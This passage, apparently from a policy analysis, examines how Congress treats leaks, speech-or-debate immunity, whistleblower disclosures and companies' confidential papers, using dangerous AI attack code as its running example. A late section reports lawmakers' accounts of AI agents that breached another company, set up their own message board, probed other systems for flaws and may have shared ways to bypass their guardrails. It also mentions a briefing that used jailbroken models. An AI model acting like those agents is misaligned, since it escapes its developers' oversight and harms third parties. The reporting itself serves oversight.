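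If the method is a private company's unclassified attack code, there is little threat of prosecution in any of the four cases. Prosecutors would have to charge a different crime, such as deliberately helping someone to damage a computer. A Member who posted the code to show the public how dangerous the model was would probably not have committed such a crime.

Floor immunity can also hurt people whom a Member wrongly accuses. On 10 February 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, read out on the House floor the names of six men that the Justice Department had blacked out in its public files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Washington Examiner's *Khanna reads names of six 'wealthy, powerful' men DOJ redacted in* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department hid them "for no apparent reason". Turley wrote in *Ro Khanna and the impunity of wealthy powerful men* (2026)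 that four of the six had nothing to do with Epstein and could have sued if Khanna had spoken elsewhere. The department had already unredacted the names at Khanna's request, so this wasn't a leak. But if a Member wrongly accused an AI company's manager on the floor of hiding a dangerous test result, the manager couldn't sue either.

### Discipline inside Congress

Each chamber can punish disclosures that the courts can't. Its security office handles suspected breaches by staff, and its ethics committee can investigate both staff and Members. According to the Congressional Research Service, both ethics committees have specific authority over certain unauthorised disclosures of intelligence. If the Senate's security office finds that an aide's breach was unintentional, it can recommend a penalty to the aide's employer or refer the case to the ethics committee.

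| Penalty | Who decides | Known use for disclosing secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand, loss of clearance or dismissal of an aide | Mainly the security office and the aide's employer | No public count |
| Ethics committee inquiry | The committee | Several, usually ending without a penalty |
| Loss of a committee seat | Party leaders or the chamber | Rare; Senator Leahy left the intelligence committee over a leak |
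| Censure | A majority of the chamber | Two Senators, in 1811 and 1844; no known case in the House |
| Expulsion | Two-thirds of the chamber | No known case |

The Senate censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading confidential documents aloud in open session, an act the Speech or Debate Clause protects from prosecution. In 1844 it censured Benjamin Tappan for leaking President Tyler's secret message about annexing Texas to a newspaper.

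Modern Members have mostly escaped formal punishment. Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* lists seven who faced accusations between 1971 and 2017, and none was formally punished. In 1987 the Senate Ethics Committee declined to investigate reports that Dave Durenberger had leaked classified information about American spy recruitment. The same year Representative George Brown, a California Democrat, quit the House intelligence committee after the Reagan administration criticised him for discussing military satellites in public. He said nobody had objected when he discussed the same subjects before joining the committee. These cases suggest that a Member has little reason to expect punishment, but they don't prove that Congress excuses leakers, because some of the seven may have done nothing wrong.

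One Member received no congressional penalty for a disclosure but lost a colleague's lawsuit over it. In January 1997 Representative Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House ethics committee, gave reporters a recording of a phone call between Republican leaders that a Florida couple had illegally intercepted. The ethics committee didn't open its inquiry until December 2004. *House Report 109-732* shows that the committee examined whether he had broken its confidentiality rules, his nondisclosure agreement, or the general duty to "reflect creditably on the House". The committee criticised him but imposed no penalty. John Boehner, who had been on the call, sued McDermott and won $60,000 in damages and more than $1 million in legal fees.

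The recording wasn't classified, so the case is a useful precedent for unmarked AI material. If a Member published the engineer's attack code, the ethics committee could rely on the general conduct rule and any confidentiality promise the Member had made.

The ethics committee can move faster when its own secrets leak. In 2026, NOTUS's *house ethics committee investigating links jim costa closed probe* reported that the committee was asking members under oath whether they had disclosed its deliberations about Representative Jim Costa. The original story had appeared only weeks earlier.

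### How prosecutors searched congressional phone and email records

Because Congress punishes so few leaks, much of the deterrent comes from the Justice Department. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, describes its methods. In 2017, the department opened four investigations into classified information published by CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. In the two *Post* cases, prosecutors sought records of two Democratic Members and 43 congressional staff, of whom 21 worked for Democrats, 20 for Republicans and two in nonpartisan jobs.

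Prosecutors mostly sought records of who had contacted whom and when, not what they had said. They could get phone records with a grand jury subpoena, without showing a judge any evidence. They needed a court order to get similar information about emails, but such an order requires less evidence than a search warrant. Most of the staff whose records they sought were chosen simply because they had seen the classified information shortly before it appeared in the press. Courts issued 40 orders forbidding phone and internet companies to reveal the requests, some of which lasted up to four years.

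The department charged nobody with disclosing classified information in any of the four investigations. In one, prosecutors obtained the contents of a former senior aide's emails and sought records for the aide's spouse, then concluded that the aide probably wasn't the leaker. The review doesn't count James Wolfe, whose records from the same search led to his separate conviction for lying to the FBI. If he is included, prosecutors sought the records of 46 people and convicted one.

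The inspector general's staff interviewed 24 witnesses and found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political or retaliatory motives. The finding is weaker evidence about the motives of the department's leaders, because former Attorney General William Barr and his former deputy Rod Rosenstein declined interviews, which the inspector general couldn't compel. The review's main criticism was that seeking records merely because someone had read a secret before it leaked "risks chilling Congress's ability to conduct oversight".

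These searches can also expose whistleblowers. One of the aides was Jason Foster, who led oversight investigations for Senator Chuck Grassley, the sponsor of the AI whistleblower bill. Empower Oversight (2024), which Foster founded, says prosecutors collected logs of his phone calls and emails. If an engineer had called an aide in Foster's position about a dangerous AI contract, the call could have appeared in those logs even if neither had leaked anything. The executive branch might then learn who had complained about one of its agencies.

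At the time, prosecutors needed no senior approval for these requests. Since November 2023, Justice Department policy has required prosecutors to get approval from the Public Integrity Section and the local U.S. Attorney before demanding such records from phone or internet companies, if the records concern a Member or relate to an aide's official duties. In September 2024, the department began requiring advance notice to the Attorney General and told prosecutors to inform the judge when a secrecy order would keep someone in Congress from learning of a request. A later Attorney General can withdraw these checks without asking Congress, as Attorney General Pam Bondi did in April 2025 with limits on seeking reporters' records.

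Supporters of these investigations can fairly say that leakers will hesitate to call a reporter if they know investigators may check phone records. Wolfe's case shows that the records can identify someone whom ordinary congressional security missed. But checking the records of everyone who read a secret also makes honest oversight riskier. A better rule would require some evidence against a particular person before investigators check that person's records, unless the leak threatened immediate harm. That exception could cover a leak of working attack code but would rarely cover a leak of evidence that an agency had ignored a warning.

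The threat to oversight has since become more direct. Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime*, describes letters that administration lawyers sent to Democrats after the November midterm elections. The White House Counsel warned the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee that planned investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality". A U.S. Attorney in Texas told the chair and four Democratic senators to preserve records for a "preliminary inquiry". One senator, Adam Schiff, had pressed the administration in August about its secret restrictions on AI models.

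Vladeck argues that the Speech or Debate Clause would almost certainly block a prosecution for conducting oversight. He also reports that President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to clear their dealings with Congress, including replies to subpoenas, through the White House. An AI company with a federal contract may therefore hesitate to answer a committee even if its members are safe from prosecution.

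### The same leak from an agency employee

A congressional aide who sends a classified method to a reporter faces much the same criminal law as an NSA analyst who does so, including section 798 if the method concerns codes or intercepts. Either can also lose their job and clearance.

The analyst is probably more likely than the aide to get caught. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news outlet. The NSA found that only six people had printed the report, and the FBI questioned her within days. A judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. An investigation of an aide may stall because a committee kept poorer records of who read a paper copy, or because the Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecutors from using what happened at a closed hearing as evidence.

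An agency employee who discloses a company's unclassified attack code may also break section 1905 of the federal criminal code, which forbids federal employees from revealing trade secrets they learn at work. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, and a convicted employee must be fired. Prosecutors rarely use the law, and it isn't clear that it covers congressional aides. It gives agencies a modest advantage over Congress in protecting this kind of material, which the secrecy laws don't cover.

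### How much difference immunity makes

Floor disclosures are very rare, which suggests that immunity has not made Members careless. Gravel's reading is the most famous. In the early 1990s Representative Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat, put classified information about American dealings with Iraq into the Congressional Record, and the administration responded by restricting the documents it gave him. That makes two well-known cases since 1971, or about one for every 15,000 years of Members' combined service.

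That rate is too reassuring, because most Members know few secrets worth announcing. If only one in twenty held such a secret at any time, the rate would be about one case for every 700 years of service by Members who held one. The count may also miss less famous cases.

Some Members have kept secrets that they had the motive and the immunity to reveal. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew that the government was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They warned in 2011 that the public would be alarmed to learn how officials were interpreting the law, but they didn't describe the programme on the floor. Edward Snowden, who had no immunity, revealed the details two years later.

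The greater risk in Congress comes from anonymous leaks to reporters, which the Speech or Debate Clause doesn't protect. Removing the Clause's protection would not make those leakers easier to find, and it would let a president threaten Members who used secret evidence to criticise the government.

Immunity still matters when the secret is an attack method, because a single floor speech could publish the method permanently and the threat of prosecution could not deter the Member. A Member who understood the danger would have little reason to publish it, but one might do so by mistake, either by assuming the code was harmless or by inserting a whole report in the Congressional Record to prove that a company had lied.

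## How Congress handles confidential papers from companies and insiders

Marking the engineer's test report "confidential" doesn't bind a congressional committee. The engineer's employment contract may require secrecy, but the committee's members and staff never signed it. Federal judges have declined to make Congress promise secrecy before it receives business secrets. Agencies have a stronger duty to keep companies' secrets, but most agencies must give a company's papers to a committee that formally requests them. Anyone who wants attack code kept secret must therefore rely on the committee's own rules, agree on terms beforehand, or leave the code out. In 2022 a congressional aide gave an insider's complaint about Twitter to the press, but the insider's lawyers had already removed the most sensitive details from Congress's copy.

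### Privileges that a committee can ignore

Companies often have their lawyers handle sensitive reports so they can claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court. *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to label such communications and clearly mark proprietary information before any inquiry begins.

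These labels help a company argue its case, but a committee can reject the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains that committees must accept constitutional privileges, such as the right not to incriminate oneself. They have generally treated court-created privileges, including attorney-client privilege, as optional. A committee weighs its need for the information against the possible harm from disclosure, and usually gives a valid claim substantial weight. On the House Science Committee, the chair decides, subject to appeal to the full committee.

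The Supreme Court cast some doubt on this practice in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), when it remarked that people who receive committee subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges". The remark wasn't part of the ruling, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that it limits Congress's powers. The remark would do little for an AI company whose engineer had already delivered the report, because the committee could read the report before the company knew to object.

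### Why courts won't supervise committees

The main rulings on business secrets come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and collects a lot of company data. The law forbids the FTC to make trade secrets public, so companies argued that it couldn't safely give them to Congress.

In *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let the FTC give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its natural gas reserves on federal land. Representative John Moss first asked for the data as an individual Member, and the FTC refused, as it would have refused a member of the public. When he asked again as chairman of the subcommittee, the FTC agreed. Ashland sued, arguing that Congress would inevitably publish the figures. The court found no substantial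 evidence of this and endorsed the trial judge's view that courts must presume that committees "will exercise their powers responsibly".

Two years later Exxon and two other companies tried to get protection in advance. They had given the FTC data on their uranium holdings, including the projected yields of individual mines. They wanted ten days' warning before the FTC gave trade secrets to Congress, and an assurance that a committee would publish them only if a majority of its members voted to. The D.C. Circuit rejected both requests in *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978). The judges reasoned that a compulsory delay could obstruct a legitimate investigation and that a voting requirement would intrude on Congress's internal affairs. The companies complained that some committees leaked often, but the court said it would step in only if there was an immediate threat of illegal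 disclosure.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the D.C. Circuit struck down even a modest safeguard. A trial judge had ordered the FTC to telephone a company as soon as Congress asked for its documents, and to check that the request followed congressional rules. The appeals court thought the FTC's promises were enough, although one judge would have kept the order. Companies probably lost little in practice, because the FTC said it had given them ten days' notice in almost every case.

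The judges presumed that committees act responsibly because they decided that courts shouldn't supervise Congress without a concrete threat. They didn't examine how often committees had leaked, so the presumption isn't evidence that committees keep secrets. They would probably have said the same about a committee with a mediocre record.

The *Exxon* judges also said companies could sue a Member or aide who leaked, but the 1988 law on suits against federal employees has made many such claims harder to win. Damages would also do little good if the secret were attack code, because a leak could hurt a hospital or power plant that had no part in the dispute, whereas a leak of mine yields hurts the company that owns the mine. A judge might be more willing to intervene in a case involving attack code, but the D.C. Circuit has said that courts can't stop Congress from disclosing information it already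 holds, at least when disclosure serves a valid legislative purpose.

*Exxon* left companies some protection. The FTC may not release trade secrets at the casual request of a single Member. It needs a formal request from a committee, a subcommittee or a chairman acting in an authorised investigation, and it must tell Congress which information is confidential. It also should not volunteer trade secrets, though it may tell Members and staff in general terms what data it has. If other agencies followed the same practice, one could tell a committee that an AI company had reported a successful attack on a control system, and let the committee decide whether it needed the report.

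### Stolen papers

The papers an insider discloses may belong to someone who never agreed to share them. In the early 1990s Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm, copied confidential documents belonging to the firm's client, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The firm sued him in 1993, and a state court ordered him to surrender any documents he still had and not to disclose anything. Copies still reached reporters, academic institutions and a House subcommittee investigating tobacco. Its chairman, Henry Waxman, said on the radio that the documents were "evidently stolen".

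Brown & Williamson obtained subpoenas against Waxman and Representative Ron Wyden so that it could inspect and copy the documents they held. The D.C. Circuit refused to enforce the subpoenas in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* (1995). It held that the constitutional immunity protecting Members from lawsuits over their legislative work also protects them from having to produce documents for someone else's lawsuit. The judges relied on an earlier ruling that a committee may use papers in its official work even if an outsider obtained them unlawfully. Members lose this protection if they helped steal the papers.

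The court left open whether Congress may keep stolen property, because Brown & Williamson had asked only for copies and couldn't explain how copies would help it. The Members had argued, in effect, that an owner could never recover papers once Congress had them, but the judges said they were "not prepared to accept that argument". They gave the example of a thief giving a committee an unpopular person's psychiatric records. They also suggested, without deciding, that Members might face prosecution for knowingly receiving stolen goods.

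An AI company in the same position probably couldn't make a Member reveal which pages an engineer had handed over, but it could sue the engineer, as the law firm sued Williams. Its claim to recover its property would be stronger if the engineer had taken model weights, since their value depends on competitors not having them.

### What agencies owe companies and committees

An agency that receives the engineer's report has legal duties that a committee doesn't. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the criminal code, bars its staff from revealing trade secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The exemption only permits an agency to refuse a request, while the Trade Secrets Act generally requires it to. If the agency decides to release a company's papers anyway, the company can ask a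 court to stop it.

Congress isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes, so a reporter or competitor can't use the act to get the engineer's report from a committee. But a company also has no equivalent lawsuit if a committee decides to publish the report.

Agencies can't use these laws to keep papers from committees. The Freedom of Information Act states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", according to POGO's *5 USC §552*. Agencies and companies have sometimes cited the Trade Secrets Act to justify refusing, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign in the act's legislative history that Congress meant it to apply to Congress or its employees. If that reading is right, the act's penalties don't apply to a congressional aide who leaks a company's attack code.

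*When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (Baugh, Cooke and Heller, 2022) describes how agencies' rules differ on who in Congress can get a company's documents and whether the company is told. The Food and Drug Administration must give broad access to a committee chairman with an authorised request, but it treats a request from an individual Member like one from anyone else. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must tell a company immediately when a committee asks for its trade secrets, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must also send the company a copy of the request. These notices generally don't let the company block disclosure, but they give it time to negotiate.

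Members can sometimes get papers without a chairman's help. Under a law known as the Rule of Seven, seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, can together request information from agencies. House Democrats used it to seek the Trump Organization's papers about its Washington hotel, which the company had leased from the General Services Administration. They eventually received them, and the Oversight Committee published some of the company's financial material. The release was authorised, but it shows that an agency's promise of confidentiality may not keep papers private once Congress seeks them.

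The same could happen to test results that AI developers share under the June 2026 order on frontier models. The order promises developers confidentiality, but a president can't remove Congress's power to investigate by order. Agencies would still have a reason to resist giving Congress the results, because developers take part voluntarily and might stop if Congress received them. Baugh and colleagues observe that this kind of concern can powerfully limit disclosure. The Justice Department has also interpreted the Freedom of Information Act's provision on Congress to cover only requests from the chairmen of oversight committees.

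Agencies can label sensitive material that isn't classified as "controlled unclassified information", but the label gives limited protection in Congress. An agency doesn't need a written agreement before it shares such material with a congressional office, so it could send attack code to a committee without agreeing on how the committee will store it. The Transportation Security Administration's rules on sensitive security information do not appear to apply to Members, committees or staff.

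Congress has occasionally written strict rules for itself, as it did for individuals' tax returns, but no such law covers a file that explains how to attack a power grid. Only the tax committees may routinely obtain the returns. Any other committee needs a House or Senate resolution that explains why it wants them and states that it can't reasonably get the information elsewhere, and it may receive them only in closed session.

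### Papers in a Member's personal office

An engineer who gives a report to a Member's own office rather than to a committee loses even the protection of the committee's rules. Under House Rule VII, papers that a Representative's office receives in its official work are the Representative's personal property. Senators own their papers by long custom.

The Member can therefore copy an unclassified report, forward it to a committee or an agency, or show it to a reporter, all without a vote. The Member's staff can do the same if the Member approves. The company might have a claim over its trade secrets, and the Member's chamber could punish a serious abuse, but no general rule requires the office to ask the engineer before sharing the report.

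A promise of confidentiality is therefore worth asking for, but it depends on the Member's honour. In the tobacco case, the two Members argued in court that Wyden had promised confidentiality to the person who supplied the documents, and that enforcing the subpoenas would jeopardise that promise. The supplier, a lawyer named Richard Scruggs, later identified himself. An engineer would have much less protection if the Member changed their mind, because a court is unlikely to order a Member to keep quiet.

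Retiring Members own their papers, so they can keep them, destroy them, or donate them to a university library on whatever terms they choose. The rules that seal some House committee records for 50 years don't apply to these papers. But any copy a Member gave to a committee belongs to the chamber and stays there. One copy of an engineer's report could therefore be locked in the National Archives while another is in a former Member's home.

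### Three disclosures that reached the press

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, sent internal company documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021. Her lawyers also gave Congress copies with the names of users and lower-level employees removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021). She had already given documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September. She testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. That month, a group of other news organisations obtained the redacted copies.

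Accounts differ on how reporters got the Facebook papers. According to Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021), some 300 journalists gained access through the Senate subcommittee that had received them. But according to Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, Haugen herself offered reporters redacted copies on a video call on 7 October. The standard note on the resulting stories, printed in Gizmodo's *Hey Kid, Wanna See Some Leaked Facebook Docs?*, says that news organisations obtained the versions "received by Congress", which fits either account. Haugen clearly wanted the press to have the papers, so the case is weak evidence that Congress betrays insiders, even if someone there supplied some of the copies.

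The Haugen case is better evidence about redaction. Her lawyers removed names to protect people's privacy, but the papers still described how Facebook detected propaganda and other abuse. Gizmodo decided to have them reviewed further before publication so that criminals and spies wouldn't get "a roadmap" for defeating those controls. It recruited six outside experts, including computer scientists and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. A journalist with access, writing in Nieman Lab's *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it*, called the papers "poorly redacted" and said that reporters could download them from a Google Drive. The detection methods stayed out of public view at first mainly because journalists withheld them. If the papers had contained working attack code, hundreds of people could have had it before anyone reviewed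 it for danger.

Lawyers for Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, were more careful. In July 2022, he accused the company of serious security failures and of misleading regulators, in a disclosure of about 200 pages that went to the SEC, the FTC, the Justice Department and several congressional committees. The copy in Whistleblower Aid's *Twitter whistleblower disclosure* is labeled "Further Redacted for Congress". CNN, as quoted by Poynter, reported that the version for Congress left out sensitive details of the national security claims. A fuller version, with supporting documents, went only to the Senate intelligence committee and the Justice Department's national security division.

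CNN got its copy of Zatko's disclosure from "a senior Democratic aide on Capitol Hill", according to the CNN story carried by KTVZ. CNN published the story on 23 August, within two months of the disclosure. Zatko's lawyers confirmed that the document was genuine but said the law barred them from sharing it, according to PBS's *Former head of Twitter security files whistleblower complaints*. If the aide worked in a personal office and the Member approved, the handover may not have broken any rule.

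The fuller version does not appear to have reached the press. The Senate intelligence committee's stricter rules may have helped, but far fewer people had that version, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The redactions protected the national security details in the leaked copy no matter how carelessly readers handled it. The redacted copy still gave Congress enough to act on, since Zatko testified publicly before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September.

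The third disclosure concerned OpenAI. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's nondisclosure agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting to regulators. Reuters reported that it received their letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The letter was about contract terms, so it had no attack method to remove. Its most sensitive information was the whistleblowers' names, which the press coverage did not reveal. Publicity probably helped the whistleblowers by putting more pressure on the SEC to respond.

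In both the Twitter and OpenAI cases, a congressional office gave an insider's complaint to reporters within weeks. An engineer should therefore assume that journalists may read anything sent to an ordinary congressional office. That would be acceptable for a memo about managers who ignored a test result, and might even be what the engineer wants, but attaching the attack code would be a serious mistake.

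### How companies bargain over terms

Companies usually negotiate with committees instead of going to court. Committees often accept less than they asked for because enforcing a subpoena can take a long time. Crowell & Moring's guide *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* lists possible compromises, such as providing fewer documents, answering questions in writing, and letting the committee review material such as trade secrets in private. The Congressional Research Service also lists redactions that the committee accepts and the "friendly subpoena", which a company welcomes because it provides legal cover for handing over papers that another law appears to protect. The committee decides whether to agree to any of these terms.

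In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and several lawmakers have since asked OpenAI for information about the breach. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 10 August that 29 House Democrats had asked how OpenAI monitored agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for records on 9 September. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation. Hawley probably has the strongest bargaining position, because the Democrats are in the minority and can't issue a subpoena on their own.

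Full records of the breach could be dangerous because some of the methods used might still work against other systems. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) describes agents that set up their own message board, looked for security flaws in other companies' systems, and may have shared "hacks to bypass their guardrails". Neither Rozen's report nor ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) mentions any arrangements for protecting what OpenAI sends back.

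The table shows how the usual terms could apply to those records.

| Term | What OpenAI would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | An account of how it monitored the agents and who made the decisions | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Redaction | The agents' messages without the attack steps | The company may remove embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones |
| Reading without copying | Full records, in a room that OpenAI or the committee controls | Readers can remember short details, and can't check their notes later |
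| Staff-only review | Full records, for one or two technical aides who then brief Members | Members depend on the aides' judgement |
| Friendly subpoena | Papers that the company fears it can't lawfully volunteer | It adds no secrecy |

Written answers are the safest way to give Congress dangerous details, but also the easiest for a company to abuse. OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on 31 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the Democrats wrote again on 29 October to complain that the reply had not mentioned two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach. The new letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave the company until 13 November to answer. In it, the Democrats also challenged OpenAI's firing of three researchers. The company accused the researchers of breaking its rules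 on sensitive information, but they say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

The omitted warning contained no attack method, so OpenAI could have described it without helping hackers. A committee that asks about such decisions gives a company much less excuse for secrecy than one that demands every log. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and published report, according to ABC News.

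If a committee accepts redacted records, it needs to check whether OpenAI removed only the dangerous parts. It could ask the company for a list of every deletion and the reason for it, then send one technical aide to the company's office to compare a sample with the originals. The aide would need to be expert enough to recognise an attack method and independent enough to object if a deletion hid a manager's mistake instead.

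## What happened when Congress held dangerous technical information

Congress has rarely held anything as dangerous as the engineer's attack code. The nearest equivalents are the military and nuclear secrets that Members knew between 1943 and 1953, and what AI companies and the NSA told them about Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. Several of these secrets got out, mostly because a Member talked carelessly in public. The Members usually revealed that a danger or weapon existed, not how to reproduce it. But in 1943 an enemy may have learned from one sentence exactly what to fix, and in 1953 a few pages of a committee's history of the hydrogen bomb disappeared on a train.

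### The depth-charge remark

In June 1943 Representative Andrew May, a Kentucky Democrat who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, spoke to reporters after returning from a tour of the Pacific. He told them, apparently as good news, that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges too shallow. News agencies distributed the remark and newspapers printed it.

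Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, later blamed May for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. People still repeat these numbers, but nobody has shown that they are right. For Lockwood's claim to hold, the Japanese must have changed their depth-charge settings because of May's remark, and the deeper charges must have sunk ten submarines that would otherwise have escaped. The navy lost 52 submarines in the war, many without survivors who could explain what happened. Japanese crews could also have worked out for themselves that their charges were exploding too high. The navy's Pacific submarine force later concluded that the Japanese never discovered how deep its submarines could dive. That weakens Lockwood's claim but doesn't refute it, since a slightly deeper setting could still have sunk some submarines.

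Even if May's remark caused no sinkings, it was a bad disclosure because it contained both the evidence and the operational detail. A Japanese officer who read it could act on it without a diagram or stolen document. A Member trying to reassure reporters could make the same mistake with the engineer's report by saying that the model got into the control system only because the operators had never changed the factory password. An attacker who read this would know to try the factory password first.

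### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

The army hid the cost of the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress, although some Members noticed the construction. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wasteful war spending, asked about a huge land purchase in Washington State. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. The next month Truman wrote to a judge in Spokane that the plant there was for "a terrific explosion for a secret weapon that will be a wonder". He had revealed the plant's purpose to someone outside the project, but he couldn't have explained how the weapon worked because Stimson hadn't told him.

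By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could hide from Congress. In February, Stimson, General George Marshall and the government's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, briefed three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. They briefed four senior senators in June. The leaders learned what the project was for and why it cost so much, and they got the money through Congress without a public debate.

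No known leak came from these seven people. Soviet intelligence got the bomb's design from scientists inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The briefings are a good precedent for telling a few leaders that a danger exists, but they can't show that Congress would have protected the design, since the leaders didn't need to know it. The executive also told the leaders what it wanted them to know, in order to get funding, whereas an engineer who thinks an agency is hiding a danger needs Congress to hear something the agency would prefer to keep quiet.

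### The Joint Committee and the hydrogen bomb

After the war Congress gave itself much fuller access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee's members could see Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. From 1954 the committee could also classify information that originated in its own work, which solved a problem committees now face with a private company's attack code. The committee lasted until 1977, and no known leak of a weapon design has been traced to one of its members.

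On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat, said on television that American scientists were trying to build a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The government was then debating in secret whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Few people noticed the broadcast until the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November. President Truman was furious. At the end of January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would go ahead.

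Johnson was arguing for more secrecy at the time, because he thought scientists were too eager to share what they knew. Four years earlier, he and May, who made the depth-charge remark, had sponsored the War Department's bill to control atomic energy, which proposed heavy penalties for breaching security. Both men clearly cared about secrecy but didn't recognise that the information they were discussing was secret.

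The remark didn't help anyone build a hydrogen bomb, because Johnson had no method to give away. American scientists didn't find a workable design until 1951. Soviet scientists were already working on the problem, and Fuchs had told them about early American ideas. The most important effect was probably in the United States, where the public learned of a decision that officials had meant to make without it. Whether that was harmful depends on whether one thinks officials should have made the decision that way.

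Johnson also misstated, or at least exaggerated, the power of American bombs. He said the United States already had a bomb six times as effective as the one dropped on Nagasaki, but the most powerful one it had tested by then was a little over twice as effective. The broadcast would have misled anyone who used it as evidence of American progress.

### The pages lost on the train

The worst known loss of technical detail connected with the Joint Committee involved a secret history of the hydrogen bomb. The committee's staff compiled it in 1952, partly to show that officials had moved too slowly. They sent a six-page extract to John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who worked on the bomb, to check. In January 1953 Wheeler took the pages on an overnight train to Washington and lost them.

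The extract named lithium-6 as a useful fuel and mentioned compressing it with radiation, the central idea that had made the bomb practical. The FBI searched the train and the track but never found the pages. President Eisenhower, who had just taken office, reprimanded the atomic energy commissioners in person. Wheeler received a formal reprimand and kept working. No evidence has emerged that the pages reached the Soviet Union, although a spy who found them would have had good reason to keep the discovery secret.

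The committee's staff created the risk, although it would be unfair to call this simply a congressional leak, because Wheeler worked for the government's weapons programme and had a clearance. To settle an argument about delay, the staff gathered ideas scattered through the commission's files into a few pages that fit in an envelope. They could have shown when officials learned of the radiation idea, and how long those officials waited, without explaining it.

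Committee staff investigating an AI company could easily do the same. A chronology of who knew about the engineer's test and when would be very useful at a hearing, and staff would naturally describe what the model did at each step. The chronology would then contain a short summary of the attack that is easier to lose and to understand than the original code.

### AI companies in closed briefings

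In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new models' cyber abilities. Axios learned of the briefings from a committee aide and reported them in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The aide said they covered the risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models. Both companies then also spoke about the briefings, and OpenAI said it had given several to House and Senate committees that week.

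Members spoke even more freely about a different briefing, in which presenters showed them how someone could use jailbroken models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had seen after "just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that most of it was "readily off the shelf". Neither man repeated a prompt or named a model in those remarks. Ogles did tell potential attackers that the tools were easy to get, but people who follow the subject already knew that.

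On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the committee in a closed briefing. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the session was led by Logan Graham, from the company team that tests its own models by attacking them, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy team. An aide who attended said that members saw the model "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Another attendee said members asked about computing power and which agencies were using Mythos. The committee's Democrats also wanted a classified briefing.

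Reporters therefore found out who gave the briefing, what it was about and how members reacted. The published accounts don't identify the software in the demonstration or explain how Mythos found its flaws. This is roughly the desired result, but it is weak evidence that the committee can keep an attack secret. Anthropic chose what to show, and members had nothing dangerous to reveal if it picked a flaw that someone had already fixed, as a sensible company would.

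Attendance was a more obvious problem. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the May demonstration. So did Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. Ramirez was due to hear about it from staff. That is normal for a busy Member, but each retelling can leave out the conditions under which a model did something, and those conditions may determine whether the result is alarming.

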